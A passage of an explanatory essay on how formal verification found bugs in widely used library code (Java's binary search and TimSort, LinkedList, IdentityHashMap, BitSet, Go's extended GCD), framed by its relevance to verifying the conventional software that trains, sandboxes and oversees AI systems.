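# What formal verification of production algorithms teaches about verifying safety-critical AI code

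## What does it mean to prove that a program is correct?

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. Developers release most software without such a proof, relying on testing and review, and the remaining bugs appear in use. In a few cases, though, researchers have tried to prove library code correct when it was already running on billions of devices, and found bugs that years of review and testing had missed. These cases are relevant to the newer question of how far developers of advanced AI could rely on proof for the conventional software that trains, confines and monitors their models.

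Binary search is small enough to show the whole method of proving a program correct, including one way a proof can mislead.

### A program and its contract

An array is a numbered row of values. Given an array in increasing order and a value to look for (the key), binary search compares the key with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. A billion elements take about thirty rounds. In outline, for an array `a` of `n` elements with positions starting at 0:

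```
low = 0, high = n − 1
as long as low ≤ high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] equals the key: return mid
    if a[mid] is below the key: low = mid + 1
    if a[mid] is above the key: high = mid − 1
return −1
```

The variables `low` and `high` mark the two ends of the stretch that the program still has to search.

For a function like this, the specification is usually a contract. The precondition is what callers must guarantee, here that the array is sorted. The postcondition is what the function then guarantees, which is that a result of 0 or more is a position that holds the key and a result of −1 means the key is not in the array. A program that meets such a contract is functionally correct, meaning that it computes the right result, a stronger guarantee than not crashing.

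A contract can easily be too weak. If it omits the clause about −1, a one-line program that always returns −1 satisfies the rest. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives a similar example. If the contract for an absolute-value function requires only that the result be zero or more, a function that always returns 0 passes. Such proofs are vacuous, meaning that they are valid but the statement they prove is too weak or too empty to constrain the program.

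Many verification projects aim lower than functional correctness and try to rule out undefined behaviour, which occurs when a program performs an operation whose result the language does not define, such as reading outside an array in C. The program may then crash, return garbage or continue with no visible error. Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, note that ruling out undefined behaviour is enough for memory safety but not for full correctness. The program that always returns −1 never touches the array, so it is safe in this sense even though it is incorrect.

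### From tests to proof

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. Fuzzing runs the program on very many generated inputs and checks for crashes. Either can show that a program is wrong. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, presents four plausible versions of binary search that fail on arrays of one or two elements: one loops forever, one misses the element it should find, one reads outside the array, and one returns a position that does not exist. A tester who tried very small arrays would soon catch all four. But passing tests cannot show that a program is right, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Even a program that multiplies two 32-bit integers has 2<sup>64</sup> of them, over eighteen quintillion, as Meyer points out.

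Proving a program correct means reasoning about its text without running it. The computer scientist Tony Hoare set out rules for this in his 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. His notation `P {Q} R` means that if the statement P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Loops are the hard part because the number of passes may not be known in advance. Hoare's rule for them relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. If the invariant holds before the loop starts and each pass preserves it, then by mathematical induction it holds after any number of passes. The term "invariant" also applies to a statement that stays true throughout the life of a data structure.

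A suitable invariant for the program above is that every element before `low` is smaller than the key and every element after `high` is larger, with `low` and `high` staying within the array or at most one step past its ends. Meyer proves a close variant, and the argument carries over:

1. At the start there is nothing before `low` and nothing after `high`, so the invariant holds trivially.
2. If `a[mid]` is below the key then so is everything before it, because the array is in order. Moving `low` to `mid + 1` therefore discards only elements that are too small. The same reasoning covers `high`.
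3. If the loop ends without finding the key, `low` has passed `high`. Every position is now on one side or the other, so the key is absent and −1 is the right answer.
4. The stretch from `low` to `high` gets shorter on every pass and cannot shrink below nothing, so the loop must end.

Termination needs its own step because Hoare's notation covers only programs that finish. With that step, the argument applies to every array length and every key. It also relies on an easily missed assumption that `mid` lies between `low` and `high`. If it does not, the program may read outside the array in step 2, and the stretch may fail to shrink in step 4. The assumption holds for the integers of mathematics because the average of two numbers always lies between them.

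### The midpoint bug

Java's standard integer type has 32 bits, and the largest value it can hold is 2,147,483,647. Take `low` = 1,200,000,000 and `high` = 1,400,000,000. Both fit comfortably, and so does their average, but their sum does not. What happens next depends on the machine. Hoare described three rules that a computer might follow when a result is too large, and they lead the same line of code to different ends:

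| Arithmetic | `low + high` | `mid` | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical integers | 2,600,000,000 | 1,300,000,000 | Continues correctly |
| Overflow has no result | none | none | Stops at this line |
| Overflow gives the largest value | 2,147,483,647 | 1,073,741,823 | Loops forever, if the key lies between `low` and `high` |
| Overflow wraps around (Java) | −1,694,967,296 | −847,483,648 | Looks up a negative position and fails |

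Writing the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the problem. The difference is 200,000,000, half of that is 100,000,000, and the result is 1,300,000,000, with no intermediate value larger than `high`.

Java's library contained the faulty line. Bloch (2006), who wrote that version, recounts in *Extra, Extra* that the line was there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. An OpenJDK bug report (2004) describes such a failure. A user searched an array of 1.1 billion bytes for a value in the last position, and the program crashed when it tried to read position −1,064,671,149. Working through the arithmetic shows that the first five midpoints are correct and the sixth overflows.

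The bug appears only in arrays of at least 2<sup>30</sup> elements, roughly a billion, which explains why testing had not found it. By default, the test later added to Java's suite searches arrays of only 1,071 elements, so the old faulty code would have passed it too. Buchholz (2006) remarks in *Big.java* that a proper regression test "requires too much memory", and suggests 25 gigabytes for running the test in full.

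The case is famous because someone had already proved the algorithm correct. Bloch had learned it from Jon Bentley, who proves and then tests a binary search with the same flaw in his book *Programming Pearls*. Bentley's proof holds for a model of the machine in which integers have unlimited size, but the program ran on a machine where the sum of two integers can overflow. Bentley was aware of the gap. Meyer quotes the original 1983 column, in which Bentley calls the proof unfinished by some standards and asks how one would show the absence of errors such as "word overflow". Fourteen years earlier, Hoare had warned that properties proved from one rule for overflow need not hold on a machine that follows another.

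Bloch concludes that it is "not sufficient merely to prove a program correct" and that programmers must test as well. That is sound advice, but as a verdict on this bug it seems a little hard on proof, given that testing had missed it for just as long. A proof about the right machine does catch it, and without needing a billion elements. Marché and Filliâtre, in *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, put the old midpoint line through a verifier for C that takes overflow into account, and the verifier could not prove that `l+u` stays in range. (Bloch's own first repair for C turned out to rely on signed overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch corrected it in 2008.)

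### Three families of tools

Tools can now check such arguments, so nobody has to do it by hand. These tools fall into three families, which differ mainly in how much of the work a person has to do.

Proof assistants such as Rocq, Isabelle and Lean leave most of the work to a person, who writes a mathematical description of the program, the specification, and a proof in steps small enough for the machine to check. Automation can fill in some of the steps. A small program called the proof kernel accepts or rejects the proof, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, judges it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past it. The guarantee can cover every input and almost any property that mathematics can express. Researchers have used these tools to verify an operating system kernel and a C compiler. To verify binary search, the user would have to define `+`. With wraparound addition, the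 claim that `mid` lies between `low` and `high` is false for large values, so the proof kernel would reject any attempted proof of it.

Deductive verifiers, such as KeY for Java, Gobra for Go, Verus for Rust, and Dafny, work on annotated source code. The programmer writes contracts and loop invariants next to the code, the tool turns them into logical obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. If all the proofs succeed, the code meets its contract on every input that satisfies the precondition. If one fails, the cause may be a bug, an annotation that is wrong or too weak, or a true statement that the solver could not prove, and telling these apart can take time. In the tutorial in the Viper Project's *Binary Search*, the first attempt at an invariant includes `low < high`, which Gobra rejects because the two are equal after the final pass; `low <= high` succeeds. Later,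 Gobra cannot confirm that a search for 1 in an array with two 1s returns the earlier one. The code does return it, but the contract does not yet require this, and this type of verifier checks each call using only the called function's contract.

The finished program in that tutorial still computes `(low + high) / 2`. This is harmless on the tutorial's seven-element array, but Gobra would not have reported a problem anyway, because it does not check for overflow by default. The Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* shows that, with the check switched on and a very long array, Gobra reports an error at exactly that expression, and none after the repair. KeY, the verifier used to discover a bug in Java's sorting routine TimSort, has a similar setting. By default it treats Java's integers as mathematical ones. KeY's list of options labels this choice "unsound" because it permits proofs of properties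 that real Java programs lack. People usually accept this because the proofs are often easier.

Language designers have dealt with integer overflow in other ways. Dafny's guide verifies a binary search that uses the old midpoint line, and the proof is correct because Dafny's integers have no upper limit. Copying that line into Java would bring the bug back. Verus' *Integer types* describes a stricter rule that allows unlimited integers in specifications and proofs but not in executable code, so an executable midpoint calculation must use a fixed-width type.

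Bounded model checkers require the least work from the user. CBMC, for C, and Kani, for Rust, need a proof harness, a short piece of code like a unit test that calls the function with symbolic values standing for all possible inputs. The tool replaces each loop with a limited number of copies of its body, translates the result into a logical formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks a rule. Many of the rules, such as never reading outside an array, are built in, so the user can check some properties without writing a contract. When the tool finds a violation, it can usually produce the input that causes it.

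If the limit on loop steps is too low, the tool can miss bugs that appear only after more steps. *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, in the CProver manual, describes an extra check, placed after the last copy of the loop, which fails if the loop could still continue. When the check passes, the limit was high enough and the result covers every run that the harness allows, but the harness may be narrow. An example in the CBMC documentation checks a binary search on an array of 16 elements, for which five copies of the loop are enough. The result is complete for 16 elements but cannot reveal the overflow, because the midpoint calculation doesn't overflow on so short an array. Kani and CBMC can check for arithmetic overflow, but to find this one, someone has to write a harness in which `low` and `high` can become large.

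### What a proof takes on trust

Every verified program depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold but is not itself proved. For a verified binary search in Java, this includes the contract, the verifier's model of Java's integer behavior, the verifier and its solver, the Java compiler and virtual machine, and the processor. Bentley's proof was wrong only in its model of integers.

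The amount of code that users must trust varies from tool to tool. A small kernel reduces the amount of proof-checking code that users of a proof assistant must trust. Deductive verifiers often rely on several layers of software. AutoProof, which Meyer uses for binary search, passes its obligations to a tool called Boogie, which in turn relies on the solver Z3. Cook and colleagues say that nobody has formally verified the tools in their own project, including Kani and CBMC, and that confidence in them rests on testing, fuzzing and years of use. Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove the compiler and the hardware correct too, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt. Some projects have since verified parts of this software and hardware, but verified programs still fail, mostly at the boundaries of what their proofs covered.

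### The AI code in question

Three kinds of conventional software around advanced AI are candidates for the same kind of proof. A training pipeline prepares data, computes gradients (the small corrections that adjust a model as it learns), runs reinforcement learning, and stores checkpoints (saved copies of the model). A sandbox limits what a running program, such as an AI agent, can read, change or contact. Oversight infrastructure authorizes, records, monitors and halts what AI systems do. People or AI tools write all of this in ordinary programming languages, and much of it consists of functions that someone could write a contract for. Proving properties of a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, is a different problem. Hoare's method requires someone to state the intended behavior rigorously as assertions about a program's variables, and nobody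 yet knows how to state honesty or harmlessness as assertions about billions of learned numbers.

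## How did a failed proof expose the bug in TimSort?

Tim Peters designed the sorting routine TimSort for Python in 2002. Bloch, whose binary search contained the midpoint bug, adapted it for Java, where it became the standard way to sort objects, and Android also adopted it. *Fixing the Sorting Algorithm for Android, Java and Python* (de Gouw and de Boer, 2015) puts the number of computers, phones and cloud services that use it well into the billions. De Gouw and de Boer's group tried to prove the Java version correct with KeY and could not, because certain very large arrays made the code crash. The group offered Java's maintainers two repairs, one with a machine-checked proof and one with a pen-and-paper argument. The maintainers chose the second, and in 2018 other researchers found a mistake in that argument.

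### Runs and the stack that holds them

Real data is often already partly in order, and TimSort uses that order to save work. It goes through the array from left to right and splits it into runs, which are stretches already in order, reversing any that descend. If a run is shorter than a set minimum (16 to 32 elements in Java, depending on the array's length), TimSort extends it by inserting the next few elements where they belong. It merges neighbouring runs two at a time until only one is left. In the best case, as Peters notes in *listsort.txt*, sorting N elements takes only N−1 comparisons.

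The program starts merging before it has found all the runs. It keeps the lengths of the waiting runs on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its top. After pushing a new length onto the stack, it compares the top three. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, call these lengths C, D and E, with E the newest, and set out the rules:

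- If C ≤ D + E, merge D with C when C is shorter than E, and otherwise with E.
- If C > D + E but D ≤ E, merge D with E.
- If C > D + E and D > E, stop merging and look for the next run.

After each merge, the program applies the rules again to the new top three runs. The rules are meant to maintain an invariant: every run on the stack is longer than the run above it, and longer than the two runs above it combined.

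Java relies on this invariant to size the stack, which it stores in an array whose length is fixed before sorting starts. Suppose four runs are on the stack when the program pushes a fifth. If the four obey the invariant and none is shorter than 16 elements, their lengths from the top down are at least 16, 17, 34 and 52. Those add up to 119, and the new run has at least one element, so five runs need at least 120 elements. For inputs shorter than that, Java allowed five entries, one more than they should need. The minimum lengths grow like the Fibonacci numbers, so forty runs need about 2.9 billion elements, more than a Java array can hold, and forty entries looked like enough for the largest inputs.

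Python reserved 85 entries for every sort. Java's developers found that this added too much overhead for arrays of around a hundred elements, according to a comment in Oracle's *TimSort.java* (2009, later revised). They therefore kept close to the smallest sizes that the invariant seemed to permit.

### How the invariant breaks

De Gouw and colleagues give a short counterexample. The stack below has its oldest run on the left and its top on the right.

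| Step | Stack | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 120, 80, 25, 20 | Nothing; the invariant holds |
| Push 30 | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 | 25 ≤ 20 + 30 and 25 < 30, so it merges 25 with 20 |
| After the merge | 120, 80, 45, 30 | 80 > 45 + 30 and 45 > 30, so it stops |

The invariant requires the 120-element run to be longer than the two runs above it combined. This held when those runs had 80 and 25 elements, but the merge increased the 25 to 45, so they now total 125. The program does not detect the violation because it compares only the top three lengths, and 120 is now the fourth.

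One violation does no harm, and the array still ends up sorted. But a run that is too short takes up less of the array than the invariant assumes, which leaves room for more runs. With enough violations the stack outgrows its array. In 2015 the researchers filed a report, OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, with a program that constructs such inputs. Working through its arithmetic by hand, with a minimum run of 16, gives a stack whose top eight entries are

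297, 159, 137, 78, 58, 37, 20, 16

Two of these break the invariant, since 159 is less than 137 + 78 and 78 is less than 58 + 37. The construction avoids detection by adding short runs. When the run directly above 137 has only 21 elements, 159 passes the check by one. Runs of 19, 38 and 58 then arrive, and merges turn the 21 into 40 and then 78. By then 159 is too deep in the stack for the program to compare it with anything.

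Every second run in this pattern is too short, apart from a few at the top. Going down the stack, run lengths roughly double every two entries, whereas under the invariant they would grow about 2.6 times. The constructed stack therefore fills forty entries with about 62 million elements instead of 2.9 billion. When the next run arrives, the stack has no entry left for it, and Java stops with an error.

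The smallest array that de Gouw and colleagues report as crashing Java this way has 67,108,864 (2<sup>26</sup>) elements and needs 41 entries, but the program had only 40. Java's minimum run length drops to 16 only when the array's length is a power of two. With one element fewer, the minimum is 32, and the pattern would need a much longer array.

Ordinary data and random tests are both very unlikely to produce such a pattern. Even a test designed to produce one is awkward to run. In 2018, OpenJDK recorded that one of Java's regression tests for TimSort's stack size had started to run out of memory.

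### What the proof attempt added

Before the KeY team noticed the broken invariant, a user had described it in a 2013 bug report, OpenJDK's *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, which included a program that crashed Java. The user identified the missing comparison, suggested adding it, and warned that an attacker could use the bug to bring down a service. The user also mentioned enlarging the array, but wrote that it was "not easy to prove how much space would suffice".

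Java's maintainers made the array bigger. For sorts of 1,542 to 119,150 elements, they increased it from 19 entries to 24, and for larger sorts they kept it at 40. Riggs (2013), in *Please review fix for 8011944 : Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, raised the option of an array that grows when necessary, which would have prevented this crash whether or not the invariant held, but the size stayed fixed. Android kept the 19-entry array, so sorting 65,536 elements, which can require 21 entries, could still cause a crash there.

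When de Gouw and colleagues chose TimSort as a hard test for KeY, Java's bug tracker listed the problem as fixed. KeY requires a contract for each method, and also a class invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every call. The method that pushes a new length must never run out of room. To prove that, KeY needs the invariant for the whole stack, and so the method that merges runs has to restore it for the whole stack. In an attempt on the original code, KeY arrived at an obligation it could not discharge. In words:

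- **Known:** the invariant holds for every run below the top four, and the third run from the top is longer than the top two together.
- **To prove:** the fourth run from the top is longer than the second and third together.

Nothing in the code guarantees this, and the run lengths 120, 80, 45, 30 are a counterexample. The unproved obligation also indicates the repair, because it includes the stack position that the program fails to check.

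Much of the credit for finding the bug seems to belong to the discipline of writing down the invariant for every run on the stack, rather than to the verification tool, KeY. De Gouw and colleagues write that precise specification revealed the broken invariant "in an afternoon", and that an attempt in KeY would inevitably have run into it too. Peters's own description states the invariant only for the top three runs, as Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*. After the failed proof, the team still had to work out by hand how violations build up, and then write a program that produced a crashing array, to show that Java could crash. Their result was new because it showed that the 2013 repair had not worked.

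### What the team proved

Before it stops merging, the corrected method also checks that the fourth run from the top is longer than the second and third together. On the counterexample, it reaches 120, 80, 45, 30 as before, but because 120 is less than 80 + 45, it merges 45 with 30. That leaves 120, 80, 75, which breaks the rule again, so merging continues until a single run of 275 elements remains.

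Four comparisons are enough because a merge changes only lengths near the top of the stack, and the fourth run from the top is the deepest one whose upper neighbours it can have altered. Restoring the invariant makes the counting argument for the stack array's size valid. De Gouw and colleagues proved in KeY that stacks of 4, 9, 18 and 39 entries suffice for Java's four ranges of input length, and each is slightly smaller than the stack Java had reserved.

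The team did not prove that TimSort sorts. The contract for the top-level method requires that the array exist and that the bounds of the range to be sorted be valid. Its postcondition is `true`, so the proof guarantees only what KeY adds, which is that the method finishes without throwing an exception. A method that returned at once and left the array untouched would satisfy this contract. The team had planned to prove that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input, but scaled back after finding the bug. According to the 2017 paper, they had not resumed that work.

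The proof is thorough for its narrow subject. It needed more than 500 lines of specification for about as many lines of code, because the absence of one exception depends on the invariant, and the invariant depends on nearly everything else. The team also accounted for integer overflow, which KeY's unlimited integers would have ignored. They used Java's real wraparound arithmetic for some methods and, for the rest, a setting under which a proof normally succeeds only if no overflow can occur. This revealed a second flaw. The condition stated at the start of the routine that lengthens short runs allows an input that makes a counter overflow. The flaw is harmless because no caller passes that input, but the team strengthened the condition anyway.

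They also removed Java's generic types from the code and disabled a branch that throws an exception when the caller supplies an inconsistent way of comparing elements. The proof therefore gives no guarantee when the comparison is inconsistent.

### Two repairs

Python had the same flaw as Java, and so did other projects that had copied its merging rules. Python was in no practical danger, because, as Peters pointed out in its bug tracker, no existing machine had enough memory to overflow its 85-entry stack. Peters called enlarging the stack "absurd" and noted that Java had enlarged its own in 2013, but not by enough, because the right size is hard to work out without the intended invariant. Peters also saw no point in measuring how an extra check would affect speed, since sorting R runs takes R−1 merges with or without it. Peterson (2015), in *fix merge_collapse to actually maintain the invariant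 it purports to*, put the check into Python on 25 February 2015 by adding two lines and removing one.

Other maintainers did much the same. *TimSort algorithm is incorrect* (acehreli, 2015) reported the same bug in the D language's library, and the library's developers fixed it. The XML library libxml2 reserves 128 entries, and the commit *Fix timsort invariant loop re* (2015) calls an overflow nearly impossible but adds the check anyway. Android's developers corrected the bug differently, making the additional comparison immediately after the kind of merge that causes the problem. De Gouw and colleagues proved that version too, with small changes to their specification.

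Java's maintainers again enlarged the array, from 40 entries to 49. The number came from the researchers, whose bug report listed both repairs as options. The researchers preferred the new check and had supported 49 only with a pen-and-paper analysis of the worst case. During the review, Riggs asked whether Lev Priima, the developer making the change, had considered restoring the invariant. Priima had only looked briefly at the paper and had not evaluated the formal proof when he replied. Holmes (2015), in *8072909*, then asked where "the new magic number 49" came from and how anyone knew it was big enough. In a later thread, *RFR 8073124*, Holmes discovered that the change had gone in before anyone dealt with the reviewers' final comments.

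### The mistake in the hand analysis

Auger and colleagues were studying TimSort's running time when they found that 49 was too small. Their worst-case analysis relied on a lemma that two neighbouring runs on the stack can never both break the invariant. If that were true, at least half the runs would satisfy the invariant, and the alternating pattern above would be the worst possible.

The lemma is false. Runs of 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27 elements, added in that order under the original rules, are a counterexample. The first six go on the stack without merging. Adding 26 causes three merges, first 8 with 7, then 16 with 15, then 25 with 31, which leaves 109, 83, 56, 26. Now 109 is shorter than the next two runs combined, since 83 + 56 is 139. Adding 2 causes no merge. Adding 27 makes the program merge 26 with 2, which leaves 109, 83, 56, 28, 27. Now 83 is also shorter than the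 next two runs combined, since 56 + 28 is 84. The hand proof had assumed that when two runs merged to form a length like 56, the older run was the longer one, but here the older run had 25 elements and the newer had 31.

Neighbouring violations let the stack grow even taller. Over many entries, run lengths grow by an average factor of at least 1.62 per entry when the invariant holds, and about 1.41 in the alternating pattern. Auger and colleagues show that the worst case is (1 + √7)<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 1.30. They constructed an input that needs 50 stack entries and crashed Java with it. They also proved that arrays within Java's size limit never need more than 86, one more than the 85 that Java's developers had rejected as too inefficient. The claim that no array smaller than 67,108,864 elements could crash the earlier version also relied on the false lemma, so a smaller array may be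 able to crash it.

Carine Pivoteau, one of the four researchers, reported this to Java's maintainers in OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort* and urged them to change the algorithm instead of the array. The maintainers changed the algorithm. A reviewer suggested tidying the order of terms in the new comparison, but Lea (2018), in *RFR*, declined so that it would stay consistent with the published versions. The correction went into Java 12 and 11.0.1, more than five years after the first report suggested it.

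| Java's TimSort | Entries for 1,542 to 119,150 elements | Entries for larger arrays | Run lengths checked | Input known to crash it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 40 | 3 | 65,536 elements |
| 2013 | 24 | 40 | 3 | 67,108,864 elements |
| 2015 | 24 | 49 | 3 | One that needs 50 entries |
| 2018 | 24 | 49 | 4 | None |

Changing one number had less evidence behind it than adding a comparison, though it must have looked like the cautious choice for such widely used code because it left the merging unchanged. The number 49 had to be large enough for every sequence of merges that the faulty rules could produce. Nobody had a correct invariant for those rules, so showing this took a long and intricate argument, which nobody had checked by machine. The extra comparison makes the reasoning simple enough for KeY to verify in full. De Gouw and colleagues produced both arguments, and the mistake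 was in the one they had checked only by hand.

The user in 2013 had suggested the right repair without a proof. The proof gave maintainers a reason to prefer that repair, but the 2015 review did not take the proof into account. To support the number 49, the revised source file still cites the analysis that Auger and colleagues refuted. The error no longer matters, because 39 entries are enough now that the invariant is restored.

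## What else did proofs find in trusted library code?

As with TimSort, attempts to verify four other classes in Java's library and one routine in Go's found something that reviewers had missed. Each time, the code disagreed with its documentation, its comments or the proof that its developers cited. Few of these disagreements could do much harm, and in two of the five cases the code still computed the right result.

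### A linked list that loses count

Java's library has included the class `LinkedList` since 1998. It stores each element in an object called a node, which refers to the nodes before and after it. Counting the nodes one by one would be slow, so the class also keeps the count in a field, `size`. Every call to `add` increases `size` by one without checking whether it has reached its maximum value.

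The field has 32 bits, like the midpoint in Java's binary search, but only memory limits the number of nodes. What happens to a very long list depends on how far it has grown:

| Elements in the list | `size` | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>31</sup> − 1 | 2,147,483,647 | Everything works |
| 2<sup>31</sup> | −2,147,483,648 | Reading an element by position, copying the list to an array and sorting it all throw exceptions |
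| 2<sup>32</sup> | 0 | `isEmpty` returns true, and a search for the last element returns −1, the code for "not present" |

The chain of nodes stays intact, so most of the methods that treat the list as a queue still work. But 22 of the 25 methods in `List`, the set of operations that every Java list should offer, break their documented contracts. The wrong answers in the last row seem worse than the exceptions, because a program that receives them has no sign of an error.

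Bubel (2023), in *CWI-Researchers win Google award using KeY*, credits the discovery to Hans-Dieter Hiep and Stijn de Gouw, who had also worked on TimSort. Google paid them 1,337 dollars for it. CWI's *Google award for discovering bug in Java library* says the bug had been there for decades. It was harmless for the first few years because a 32-bit machine could not hold enough nodes to trigger it. 64-bit Java, which arrived in 2002, made the bug reachable in principle, but triggering it still takes 64 gigabytes of memory. Hiep's team needed a supercomputer to reproduce the failures, with 65 gigabytes for some tests and 167 for the others.

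Hiep's team reported the bug to Oracle as a security problem in 2019. In 2020, Oracle classified it as an ordinary functional bug, because an attacker would have to control the length of a list and perform billions of operations unnoticed. The team replied that a hostile customer of a cloud service with large machines could do this, and that some failures raise no exception for a careful program to catch. Both points seem fair, but nobody has shown an attack. The team then filed the bug twice in Java's regular tracker and had received no acknowledgement by 2022. Java's developers did replace LinkedList with another kind of list in several parts of the library, possibly for speed.

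The class is awkward to repair because Java's list operations use 32-bit positions, and widening the positions would break every program that implements or uses those operations. The team instead added a check of `size` before each insertion. If the list is full, the corrected class throws an exception and leaves the list unchanged.

The KeY proof covers the methods of this corrected class that were within the study's scope, under Java's actual integer arithmetic. The class invariant requires `size` to equal the number of nodes, which rules out overflow, and requires the nodes to form a proper chain. The first contracts were strong enough to prove that no overflow occurs, but too weak for anyone writing a program that uses the list. For example, the contract for `set`, which replaces one element, would have allowed a version that also erased all the others. The team later strengthened the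 contracts to describe the list's contents. The team left out methods that take another collection as input, such as `addAll`, and the code that saves lists to files. They also had to assume that other classes in the same package don't interfere with the list, because `size` is not private and those classes can overwrite it.

### Correct code with a false comment

Since 2011, Java has used dual-pivot quicksort to sort plain numbers, as opposed to objects. Ordinary quicksort picks one element, the pivot, moves smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side in the same way. The dual-pivot version picks two pivots and divides the array into three parts. The central method has about 340 lines, written for speed. For example, it estimates a seventh of a length by adding an eighth of the length, a sixty-fourth of the length, and one, because computers can divide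 by powers of two quickly.

*Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, by Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues, uses KeY to prove that this code sorts. The TimSort contract required only that the method finish without an exception. The Quicksort contract also requires the final array to be in increasing order and to be a permutation (a reordering) of the original, and it requires the method to change nothing in memory except the array. Without the permutation requirement, a method that filled the array with zeros would pass.

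The team proved the three main properties in separate rounds, first the order, then the permutation, then the absence of overflow, and in each round assumed what they had already proved. To make the code manageable they split the long method into shorter ones and replaced bit shifts with equivalent divisions. They concentrated on the quicksort part of a class that also contains three other sorting methods. (For short arrays, Java switches to a form of insertion sort, and Beckert and colleagues note that Michael Kirsten verified that separately.)

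They found no bug, but they did find a false statement in the source file. Before choosing its pivots, the routine samples five elements, and if any two are equal it falls back on a single pivot. A comment on the loop that divides the array gives an invariant, which is that the array consists of elements smaller than the pivot, then elements equal to it, then larger ones. In fact, the last part can include an element equal to the pivot. With a pivot of 5, a shortened example might look like this:

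2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 5, 9

The third 5 belongs in the middle. The final order is still correct, because the routine then sorts the last part, which moves the 5 to the left end of that part, next to the others. Beckert and colleagues found that one more comparison would make the comment true. The corrected version ran slower in a rough test on random arrays, so Java's developers have little reason to adopt it.

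A developer who later relied on this false comment to skip work on elements "larger than the pivot" could introduce a bug. Roughly the same thing happened with TimSort, where Java's developers sized an array using an invariant that the code did not maintain.

### Hash maps and bit sets

In *Formal Specification and Verification of JDK's Identity Hash Map Implementation (Long Version)*, De Boer, de Gouw and colleagues studied IdentityHashMap, a class that associates keys with values. It keeps both in a single array, each key followed by its value. A calculation on the key, called a hash, gives the first position to check. If another key is already there, the program tries the next key position, wrapping round at the end of the array, until it finds the right key or an empty slot, which means the key is absent. If the array has no empty slot, a search for an absent key never ends.

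The class invariant must therefore state that at least one slot is empty. De Boer and colleagues proved that, in recent versions of Java, 15 methods, including those for looking up and adding keys, meet their contracts and preserve the invariant. They first checked their draft specifications with unit tests and JJBMC, a bounded model checker for Java, and found mistakes in the drafts. For instance, one early contract did not account for the special object that the map stores in place of a `null` key.

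Once they had written the invariant down, they could also look for code that breaks it. They found violations in an older version of `put` and in the code that loads saved maps, which the proof did not cover. The older `put` is in the program files that Oracle distributed for Java 7. When only one empty slot is left, at about 537 million entries, it writes the new key there before checking whether it can enlarge the array. It then throws an exception, but the array no longer has an empty slot, so the next search for an absent key never ends. Newer versions check whether the array can grow before writing the key.

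The second example involves maps that a program has saved to a file. When Java reads such a file, it rebuilds the map with a faster method that never enlarges the array. An attacker could edit a saved map that has one empty slot so that a key fills it. Any program that opened the file would then loop forever. De Boer and colleagues suggest checking the invariant whenever Java loads a map. This looks like the most useful of the Java findings here to an attacker, because it requires an edited file instead of billions of operations.

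BitSet, the last of the Java classes, stores a row of bits that grows as needed. Its `length` method returns the position of the highest bit that is on, plus one. If the bit at position 2,147,483,647 is on, `length` should return 2,147,483,648, but this overflows to a negative number. The method `get(from, to)`, which copies a range of bits, compares this negative length with the start of the range and returns an empty set. OpenJDK's bug report includes a program that turns on that bit and bit 999, then calls `get` for the first thousand bits and gets an empty set. This needs only about 256 megabytes of memory, so unlike the LinkedList bug, it can occur on a phone.

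A second bug lets a program create a BitSet from an array that is too long. In the test program recorded by OpenJDK, the resulting set has a length of 1, which should mean that bit 0 is on, but every bit is off.

Tatman (2023), in *RFR: 8305734+8311905*, told Java's developers that the team found both bugs while trying to write a formal specification, as part of a bachelor's thesis. Tatman, Hiep and de Gouw (2024) explain in *Analysis and formal specification of OpenJDK's BitSet* that KeY's support for operations on individual bits was too limited for a full proof, so they combined the specification with testing instead. Stating precisely what `length` should return seems to have been the main reason they found the bugs, much as stating the precise invariant was for TimSort.

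Tatman offered a one-line repair for `get`. In *RFR: 8305734*, Marks (2023) replied for the maintainers that they probably needed to revisit the whole treatment of the highest bit. One OpenJDK draft, *BitSet.get(int, int) always returns the empty BitSet*, proposes that the class reject that position. The request for Tatman's repair closed in December 2023 without any change to the code (duke, 2023, *Withdrawn*).

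### A port that departed from its proof

The Go case began with an existing proof. Given two positive integers a and n, the extended GCD algorithm finds their greatest common divisor and integers A and B such that the divisor equals A·a − B·n. If the divisor is 1, then A·a is one more than a multiple of n, which makes A the modular inverse of a. The private key in RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, is such an inverse, so Go's library runs the algorithm whenever it generates an RSA key.

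BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, contains a version that researchers had proved correct in Rocq. Go's developers added what they described as a direct port of it in Go 1.24, and their comments cited the Rocq proof as the reason to trust the code. Three reviewers approved the change. In *GCD*, Arquint (2026) then tried to carry the proof over to the Go code using Gobra, but failed because the code differed from BoringSSL's in two ways.

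The algorithm keeps two numbers, u and v, which start as a and n. If both are odd, it subtracts the smaller from the larger. It then halves whichever is even, and repeats. In Go's version the loop ends when v reaches 0, leaving the divisor in u. Four coefficients keep track of how u and v relate to the original inputs, and the loop invariant includes these two equations:

- **Invariant (1):** u = A·a − B·n
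- **Invariant (2):** v = D·n − C·a

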